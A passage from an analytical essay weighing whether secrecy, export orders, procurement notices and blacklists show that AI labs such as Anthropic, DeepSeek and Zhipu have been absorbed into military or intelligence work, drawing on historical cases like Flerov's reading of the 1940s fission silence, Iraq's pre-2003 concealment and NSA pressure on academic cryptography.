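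The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government's best reply is that such access lets foreign rivals distil the model. But the rules do not treat giving foreigners a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing in part that the models' answers are protected information.

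The government backed down in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* put the number at around 100 American organisations. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had been using the earlier Mythos model through Anthropic's own programme. Government agencies chose the new group and published neither the names nor the criteria.

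Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models entirely, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. By December the public was using a successor, Fable 5.2, so the order has had no lasting effect on who can use Anthropic's models. The government still has the power it used to issue the order, because no court had rejected its reading of export law when Lutnick withdrew the letter.

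This episode is good evidence that the American government can control a lab's products, at least briefly, but poor evidence of absorption. The order restricted the use of two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from publishing research. If the armed forces had wanted to keep Mythos for themselves, the government would hardly have returned it to private companies after two weeks and let the public have Fable back a few days later.

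The ban on foreign employees is the closest American parallel to China's travel rules. Beijing tries to stop people with valuable knowledge from leaving the country. Washington's ban tried to stop a company's foreign employees from using what the company had made. Both governments interfered with a private lab's staff on national security grounds, without needing a military project as a reason. If the ban had lasted a year, Anthropic might have had to reorganise its research teams by nationality, and outsiders would probably have heard about the change before they learned why it was made.

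### Whether the secrecy hides a licensing system

Critics on the left and the right think the government has created a licensing system for AI models and is using secrecy to avoid admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary programme really required companies to get approval in advance. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to be approved.

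OpenAI's experience that month supports the critics. The company had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. OpenAI had formally agreed to this, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models in an evening. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system, as 高 reports. She thinks a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

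The White House denies that it licenses anything. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, but an official told the channel that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The denial is technically consistent with the executive order but hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's letters, in which the department required a licence for Fable and then said when Anthropic no longer needed one.

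Some of the secrecy can reasonably be defended. The government has to protect the test itself, and it has to protect the trade secrets of companies that volunteer unreleased models, or they will stop doing so. It also had to act quickly in June, when it believed the public already had access to a model with dangerous abilities. The Center for American Progress, though critical, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process.

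None of this explains why the framework has to be secret, since it is a set of procedures and a foreign hacker would learn little from knowing how a company applies for a review. The secrecy hurts smaller developers most. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' worry that officials are quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from left and right that wants the text published. The rule against using classification to restrain competition doesn't apply, because officials have withheld the framework without classifying it.

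The critics seem to be right about the licensing, at least as it worked in June and July. A licence is a form of control, but governments license airlines and medicines without running them. The secrecy makes abuse easier, because an administration could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one without anyone being able to prove it, but it adds very little evidence that the military directs the labs' work.

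A lawsuit may settle some of this. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, after they failed to produce the framework. It is asking for the text, the participants, the legal basis and the rules for choosing partners, but not for the classified test or threshold. If the agencies refuse, they will have to say which of the Act's exemptions they rely on. The exemptions for companies' trade secrets and for officials' internal deliberations would both fit the licensing explanation. But a White House official has acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, so if the agencies relied on the exemption for properly classified information, it would be fair to ask what the companies had agreed to do for the government besides submit to a test.

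## What earlier silences in science turned out to mean

It may take decades to learn why today's AI labs restrict their staff or hold back papers. The archives on some older silences are open, so historians can check who interpreted them correctly. The most famous example is Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that foreign journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and concluded that other countries were working on an atomic bomb. He was right about Britain and the United States, but other people have drawn similar conclusions from secrecy and been badly wrong.

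### How fission physicists stopped publishing

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, usually by a neutron. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about chain reactions for five years before anyone discovered fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented his idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with a few trusted laboratories. British physicists thought his reaction would not work and that secrecy was foreign to science.

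News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Joliot's team heard nothing for weeks and published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and after a long argument Fermi agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay their papers.

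The physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington backed the plan.

Joliot refused to join the agreement to withhold results. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would comply. They also feared losing funding for nuclear power research if others published first, and a mistaken press report had led them to believe that Americans already had. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments, and Weart thinks the paper set off official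 research in both countries.

Szilard had failed to arrange secrecy about fission research before the war, but once war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld that work, along with anything else of remotely military interest. American journals kept publishing almost as before. When Szilard pressed the US government's uranium committee for secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

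Some physicists had begun to withhold fission research before American journals restricted it. Szilard held back a paper on reactors, and Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June 1940, Berkeley researchers who had not seen the connection with fission published a paper in the *Physical Review* describing the first step towards making plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which within weeks controlled everything American scientists published on the subject, without any government involvement.

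The journal eventually had 18 withheld items, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them, submitted in early 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium and were not published until April 1946.

The American silence began well before the American bomb project. In the summer of 1940 the uranium committee was barely active, and President Roosevelt did not approve a serious effort until October 1941. Anyone who noticed the missing papers in late 1940 and concluded that the US government was building a bomb would have been about a year too early.

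### What Flerov got right and wrong

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flerov went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and no other new work on fission. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the best-known nuclear physicists had published nothing on other topics either.

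Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Flerov noticed the silence in American, British and German journals and concluded that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons. Flerov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, to Soviet science officials and finally to Stalin. The letter to Kurchatov included pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

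Fission physicists had in fact gone quiet in at least five countries, for different reasons.

| Country | When fission papers largely stopped | Work on a bomb in spring 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1939 | A government programme |
| United States | June 1940 | A government programme, growing quickly |
| Germany | September 1939 | A small army project that the army was about to give up |
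| France | September 1939 | None (two of Joliot's colleagues had fled to Britain) |
| Soviet Union | Mid-1941 | None |

Flerov was partly right about Germany. The army had run a uranium project since September 1939 and used the draft to recruit leading physicists, including Otto Hahn, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes. But in early 1942 the army's weapons office decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it soon handed the work to a civilian research council. The project had a few dozen core scientists and cost, by the usual estimates, about a thousandth as much as the American one. A Soviet mission that included Flerov went to Germany in 1945 to investigate the project and found that the Germans had not got very far.

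Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working on the British bomb, used a better method at the time. He recalled in his memoirs that he had checked the lists of university physics lectures that a German journal still published each term. Most physicists were teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, and Peierls reasoned that an all-out effort to build a bomb would have moved many of them. The lists gave some idea of how many people were working on fission, while the missing papers showed only that German physicists were keeping that work to themselves.

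Flerov's method of inferring a bomb project from missing papers would have misled anyone who applied it to the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists published good work on fission until Germany invaded in June 1941. The government then evacuated their institutes to the east, some physicists joined the army, and Kurchatov went to work on protecting ships from magnetic mines. An American who counted Soviet fission papers in early 1942 would have seen a sudden stop and might have suspected a bomb project, when the scientists had actually stopped working on fission.

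### What Soviet spies had already reported

Sources disagree about whether Flerov's letter to Stalin started the Soviet bomb project. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives the popular version, in which Flerov urged Stalin to set up a bomb programme and Stalin promptly did. The museum profile says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and Shamberg does not think it was decisive.

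Soviet intelligence had better information, and had it earlier. In September 1941 its London station reported that a British committee believed a bomb could be ready in two years, and that the chiefs of staff had decided to start building a plant. Shamberg identifies the agent as the diplomat Donald Maclean. The New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book says another spy, John Cairncross, almost certainly leaked a British scientific report. On 10 March 1942 the secret police prepared a summary of the British work for Stalin. Flerov's letter to Stalin came later, in April according to the review or in mid-1942 according to Shamberg.

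Soviet scientists had also raised the alarm while American journals were still fairly open. They learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far American and German research had advanced, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). That July, three senior academicians warned the government that Britain, Germany and the United States were working feverishly on nuclear energy. So before Flerov went to the library, the idea that other countries might want a bomb was already familiar in Moscow.

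His evidence may still have had some value because Stalin distrusted his own spies and suspected that their early reports were disinformation meant to make the Soviet Union waste scarce resources. A foreign government could plant a false document on an agent fairly easily, but it could hardly have kept research out of several countries' physics journals just to fool Moscow. The two kinds of evidence supported each other. A summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 and early 1943.

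Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the Soviet secret police, also noticed the silence and probably made the best use of it. He treated the missing papers as a reason to look for direct evidence, and asked his officers in foreign capitals to find out which research centres were working on uranium and what they were doing. Reports from London supplied the evidence.

The Americans later had the same problem with the Soviet project. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that in the late 1940s they had very little information about its progress and disagreed widely about when it would produce a bomb. They learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, only because they had just finished building a system to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. They had known for years that Soviet bomb research was secret, but they could not infer from this how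 close it was to success.

### Iraq's secrecy before 2003

Iraq's government hid so much from weapons inspectors in the 1990s that American analysts came to treat the hiding itself as evidence of weapons. In March 2005 the Robb–Silberman commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, reported that US intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

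The analysts had good reasons to be suspicious at first. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a nuclear programme far more advanced than the intelligence agencies had thought. After the inspectors left in December 1998, the agencies had little new information. According to the commission, analysts assumed that Iraq still had weapons and was good at hiding them. When they found no weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi deception, and they discounted reports that contradicted their theory, in effect requiring proof that Iraq was unarmed.

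No search could have changed the mind of someone who took both finding weapons and finding nothing as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, an observer who takes a missing paper as a sign of secret military work at an AI lab, and a published paper as a cover for it, will never find out that the lab is doing ordinary business.

Two of the agencies' mistakes are especially relevant to reports about AI labs. Iraq seemed secretive about trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, so most of the agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. Satellite pictures also seemed to show tanker trucks visiting suspected chemical weapons sites more often, but this may have been because the United States had started photographing those sites more often. Similarly, some of the growth in reports about Chinese engineers' passports since 2025 may have come from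 more journalists asking about them.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials and scientists. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Saddam Hussein had no such weapons, but his secrecy had a military purpose, which was to keep his enemies, above all Iran, unsure whether he did.

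### The NSA and academic cryptography

American cryptographers had more reason than most scientists to expect a government takeover. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency did almost all serious research on codes in the United States. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line.

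In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineers' professional society that papers at its conferences might break the rules on arms exports. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later found that the agency had not asked him to write. Stanford still took the warning seriously. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself because the university's lawyer thought it could defend a professor more easily than a student. The next year the government imposed patent secrecy orders on a cipher device invented at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a voice scrambler designed in Seattle. It lifted both orders after public protests.

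NSA director Bobby Inman wanted more control over publication. The agency suggested a law that would have put some cryptography papers under government review, a milder version of the born-secret rule for nuclear data. In 1981, a study group of academics and NSA staff instead recommended a voluntary system in which authors could show the agency their papers before publishing them.

Academic cryptography grew after 1978, although anyone who followed these events at the time could reasonably have predicted that the NSA would soon absorb it. Researchers held the first of their annual Crypto conferences in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association the next year. The conference proceedings are good evidence that the field remained outside the agency. The agency's requests did sometimes work for a while. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman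 had spoken for, after the NSA objected. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Some cryptography research really was secret, but nobody could have detected it by counting papers. Between 1970 and 1974, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography before the Americans did. The British government revealed this only in 1997. The three men had not been publishing on the subject, so no outsider could have noticed them stop. A government that wanted a hidden AI team could likewise hire people straight from university and leave the famous researchers at the public labs alone.

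### False names at a chipmaking laboratory

A state may also impose strict secrecy for an industrial purpose. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

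A former ASML engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, according to a person familiar with his recruitment. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. A second person independently confirmed to Reuters that recruits got false cards, and said the cards were meant to hide their identities from other workers in the building. Two people said the project was classified under national security and that nobody outside could know what the staff were making or even that they were there. Huawei, which helps coordinate the wider effort, kept its teams isolated from one another, and some of its chip staff slept at work during the week.

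These rules are much stricter than anything reported at DeepSeek, where the best-known restriction was on foreign travel. Yet Reuters' sources said the project's purpose was to make advanced chips without American suppliers. It is part of a national chip strategy run by a senior Communist Party official responsible for science and technology. The chips could go into weapons as well as phones, so the armed forces would benefit if the project succeeded, but Reuters did not report that they direct it.

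Aliases make sense for such a project even if it has no military customer. Former ASML engineers are still bound by confidentiality agreements, and in 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. Some of the prototype's parts are under export restrictions, and the project has sometimes used intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. If the names of staff or suppliers became public, ASML could sue and foreign governments could cut off the parts.

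Some coverage made the project sound more closely tied to AI than it was. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) describes a machine for making AI chips, but its headline could lead a hurried reader to imagine a secret effort to build an AI weapon.

Chinese work on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was never entirely hidden. A team led by a former head of light-source technology at ASML filed eight patents in 18 months, and a state institute advertised for lithography researchers on its website. In September 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on an older kind (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026). A Shanghai start-up also publicly showed a prototype light source. Experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) thought such announcements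 might be meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless.

This case is less settled than the older ones. The details of life inside the laboratory come from unnamed sources, and Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026. If Chinese archives ever open, they may show more military involvement than the sources knew about. On present evidence, though, even the use of false names is a poor guide to whether a secret project serves the armed forces.

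### Whether anyone has tested publication counts

No published study seems to measure how well falling publication counts detect secret weapons programmes, so there are no error rates to report. The closest research includes a 2012 study in which Kas and colleagues assessed countries' nuclear capabilities using scientific papers and the links between their authors. Such work can show where expertise exists, but it does not test whether a sudden lack of papers means that the experts have gone to work on a weapon.

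For a proper test, researchers would first have to list fields in which publication fell sharply, without checking which had gone secret. They would then count how many of the falls came from weapons work and how many from lost funding, commercial secrecy or a change of fashion. They would also have to look for secret programmes that left no gap in the journals, like the one at GCHQ.

Famous examples cannot replace such a test, because people remember Flerov for being right. If a Soviet chemist had written to Stalin about a similar gap in the literature on dyes, and a paper shortage had caused it, the letter would have been forgotten. The five countries in the fission table were not chosen at random either, but they show how the method can go wrong, because only two of the five silences concealed a large bomb programme in the spring of 1942.

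### Why Flerov had better evidence than today's observers

Flerov had stronger evidence than someone who notices that one AI lab has published less this year. The papers had stopped abruptly at universities and institutes in several countries, while scientists there were still competing to publish on other subjects. A lost grant or a cautious manager could explain silence at one laboratory, but hardly at all of them. The leading authors had also disappeared from the journals. Physicists had openly discussed a uranium bomb since 1939, so Flerov already knew why an army would want the research. Commercial secrecy was also a weak explanation, because hardly anyone was selling nuclear technology in 1942.

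Frontier AI also has obvious military uses, but its methods are worth billions of dollars to companies, so every lab has a commercial reason to keep quiet. DeepSeek still publishes. The situation would be closer to what Flerov saw if most of the leading labs stopped publishing on automated hacking within a few months, and the specialists who used to write those papers also disappeared from conferences and from their employers' other reports. That would be a good reason to suspect secret government work, though Flerov's mistake about Germany suggests that it would still be weak evidence of the programme's size.

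## Checking for direct evidence of military or intelligence work

An observer who suspects that a lab has become part of a military programme can look for direct evidence of military involvement as well as for secrecy. Such evidence becomes public much less often than travel limits do, but it has fewer innocent explanations.

### Four kinds of direct evidence

The table starts with the evidence that is hardest to explain in any other way.

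| Evidence | What would make it convincing | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | A military or intelligence body sets the goals of the lab's main training runs, or can veto them | A contract for one limited product |
| Dedicated computing power | That body has first claim on most of the lab's chips | A customer rents a small separate cluster for security reasons |
| Assigned staff | The lab's leading engineers work full-time under that body's officers | Engineers install a product, or a few employees are reservists or advisers |
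| A withheld model | The lab's best model goes to that body and to nobody else | The lab makes a special version for classified networks and sells its other models as usual |

Tasking comes first because a lab that takes research orders from the state has, almost by definition, been absorbed into it. A big customer can press a supplier to add a feature, but customers don't normally decide what a company researches next or forbid it to train a model for someone else. Outsiders would probably learn of such an order only from a leaked document or a former employee.

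Frontier labs are always short of chips, so a lab that gives most of its chips to one agency has few left for its other customers. Even if the agency got them by paying more than anyone else, the lab would still mainly serve that agency, which also counts as absorption.

Sending staff with a product is weaker evidence, since engineers often install complicated products and teach customers to use them. A model withheld from the public is weaker still, because suppliers often make special versions for government networks, and a lab may keep its best model private for safety or commercial reasons.

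The number of staff involved and their roles also matter. If ten DeepSeek engineers worked at a naval institute, they would be about one in forty of the company's staff, which would suggest an ordinary contract. It would be much more alarming if those ten were the people who design the company's main models.

### Why an army can use a model without the lab

The table leaves out military use of a lab's models, because an army can run an open-weight model without ever dealing with the company that made it. American businesses already use Chinese models this way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement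 with one.

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A Chinese military unit can copy those weights to a network with no internet connection and adapt the model with its own data, without telling the developer. We would therefore expect the Chinese military to use models from several leading labs even if no officer had ever spoken to anyone at those labs.

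Keeping a model closed protects it only partially. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). They did so even though neither company offers its models in China. Nobody concludes from this research that the Chinese military directs OpenAI or Anthropic.

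To show that a lab is helping an army, an observer needs evidence of help that the army could not get by downloading the lab's released models. For example, the lab's engineers might have trained a model on military data or given officers access to an unreleased model.

### What an American official told Reuters about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, claimed to have evidence of this kind. The official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports the interview, in which the official said the help went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models.

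The official said DeepSeek had provided technology services to research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The official also said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations. But the published interview does not identify any institution, contract or service, and Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data.

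The official also alleged that DeepSeek was sharing users' information with China's surveillance apparatus and had tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia, but declined to say whether the attempt had worked. Nvidia, which makes the chips, replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had lawfully acquired the model of chip it used. Every Chinese lab wants more American chips, so an attempt to smuggle some would be very weak evidence of who directs DeepSeek's work.

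DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters either. Their silence is hard to interpret, since DeepSeek also did not answer Bloomberg's questions about travel.

American officials may well have classified evidence for these claims. But they spoke during a trade war, and American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons, which is a good reason not to accept an assessment that nobody outside the government can examine. The interview is modest evidence that DeepSeek has supplied something to the Chinese military. Even if everything in it were true, it would show that DeepSeek is a supplier to research institutes, which is not evidence of absorption. The official did not allege that the PLA chose DeepSeek's research goals or controlled its chips.

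### What Chinese military buyers have asked for

Later research makes part of the official's account more plausible. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA had published over three years. They found requests for systems using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies. In August 2025, for example, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

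The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published more examples in a joint report on 20 November 2026. According to IANS, one buyer asked in a July notice for DeepSeek on a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attacking and defending computers. Another buyer wanted either DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

These are serious military uses, and some are offensive. But a procurement notice records what a buyer wanted, and the supplier may have delivered something else or nothing. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

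The notices also refer to DeepSeek as a product, and a tender for computers that run Windows does not show that Microsoft works for the buyer. None of the notices that IANS or McFaul and Bresnick describe names DeepSeek as the supplier. Several would accept models from more than one lab. A request issued in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all of which had to run on an internal military network without internet access. If DeepSeek had become the PLA's own laboratory, military buyers would have less reason to list three of its competitors.

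Some military units have tried to buy their own chips, which is mild evidence that they do not rely on DeepSeek's. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen restricted Nvidia chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and one of Alibaba's models. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further, so the request is hardly stronger evidence of military work by DeepSeek than by Meta.

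Counting mentions can exaggerate the amount of work. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees quote the same two phrases from the July notice they cite, so both documents may concern a single project. The 150 references that the State Department official cited could include many such repeats, as well as tenders for which DeepSeek was one of several acceptable models.

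An award notice naming DeepSeek as the winner would be much better evidence, especially if the contract required the company to train a model for the military or keep engineers on site. But the most sensitive contracts would probably never be made public. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their documents give a limited view of China's offensive cyber capabilities and do not support comprehensive claims about the PLA's use of AI.

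### The letter about Nvidia's help

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. He said documents from Nvidia showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026).

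The letter describes Nvidia helping DeepSeek as a customer, and the Chinese military (PLA) later using DeepSeek's models. It doesn't show that DeepSeek had a military project, though the headline could give a hurried reader that impression. DeepSeek could have published its weights and had no further part in the PLA's use of them. Making something that the PLA later used isn't enough to prove military work, since by that standard the case against Nvidia would be nearly as strong as the case against DeepSeek.

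### American blacklists and bans

In 2025 a committee of several American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed firm. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Trump administration had still not listed them because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. The approval suggests that the State Department official was not alone in suspecting DeepSeek. But companies can be listed for other reasons, including evading export controls, and the government has not published its reasons in this case.

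The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent but not DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence is only weak evidence that it has no military ties, because the list covers only companies that operate in the United States, and part of it may be classified.

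The label is also much broader than it sounds. The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu for indirect affiliation with the commission that manages state-owned companies and for affiliation with the industry ministry. It listed Tencent for an indirect affiliation with the PLA, which it did not describe. The list also includes makers of solar panels and electric cars. A few companies were listed on much stronger grounds, such as Geosun, which has a military production licence. Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label.

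This breadth matters for an older claim about DeepSeek. In April 2025 the Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a designated Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. American lawmakers have identified that military company as China Mobile, which runs one of China's main telephone networks. The Pentagon's only stated reason for listing China Mobile in 2026 is state ownership. The committee also noted that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou, as CyberScoop reported, but this is normal for a technology company in that city.

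In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order barring federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. According to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), the department was concerned that the company's servers were in China and that Chinese authorities might reach sensitive American data. Those concerns would apply to almost any online service run from China, whoever its customers were.

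DeepSeek did not immediately comment on the ban. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security. Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the Commerce Ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised to protect Chinese companies. In these replies, the ministries defended DeepSeek's right to sell its products but did not deny that it has worked with the PLA.

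### Military visitors at Zhipu

The November report contains more direct evidence, but it is about Zhipu (Z.ai). The House committees said that people associated with a bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include cyber espionage and intercepting communications, and they had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

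These visits are more informative than a tender, because anyone can download a model without going to Zhipu's offices. But the committees did not report what anyone discussed, so the visitors may have been giving Zhipu work, watching a sales demonstration or warning the company about foreign hackers. A Chinese observer who saw National Security Agency officials arrive at Anthropic could similarly suspect intelligence work, when the officials might only have come to test a model under the 2026 executive order.

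The report has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force but no public equivalent for DeepSeek. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees had received classified briefings. They had strong reason to publicise a similar channel at China's best-known AI company, so the lack of a public annex is slight evidence that they did not find one. They may instead have found one and described it in the report's classified annex.

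### Defence work at American labs

American labs have much better-documented military ties than DeepSeek does. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks.

Some of these ties resemble the evidence in the table. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models built for American national security agencies and not offered to the public. The same month, the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and executives from other technology companies lieutenant colonels in its reserve. If DeepSeek had announced a model reserved for Chinese intelligence, or one of its executives had become a PLA officer, many people in Washington would have considered the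 question settled.

Yet neither American company had become a military laboratory. Anthropic kept selling its main Claude models to the public and later refused the Pentagon's terms. Weil and the other executives were part-time advisers. OpenAI's contract was worth at most $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in 2025, that would have been less than 2 per cent of the company's revenue of about $13 billion that year.

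The labs also kept releasing models to the public while doing this work. In August 2025, two months after winning its Pentagon contract, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in more than five years. It launched GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, several months after the agreement on classified networks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, when the National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos. Both companies could keep the government's uses secret without hiding the rest of their business.

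American companies often announce defence contracts to attract investors and more customers. DeepSeek would have little to gain from announcing one, since doing so would give foreign governments another reason to ban its products. The lack of a public PLA contract is therefore weaker evidence that DeepSeek does no military work than the lack of a public Pentagon contract would be for an American lab.

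DeepSeek's steady publication is decent evidence that the Chinese military has not taken over its main research. But the American examples suggest that DeepSeek could be providing services to PLA institutes, as the State Department official alleged, without delaying any papers or models.

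## Combining the signs and avoiding false alarms

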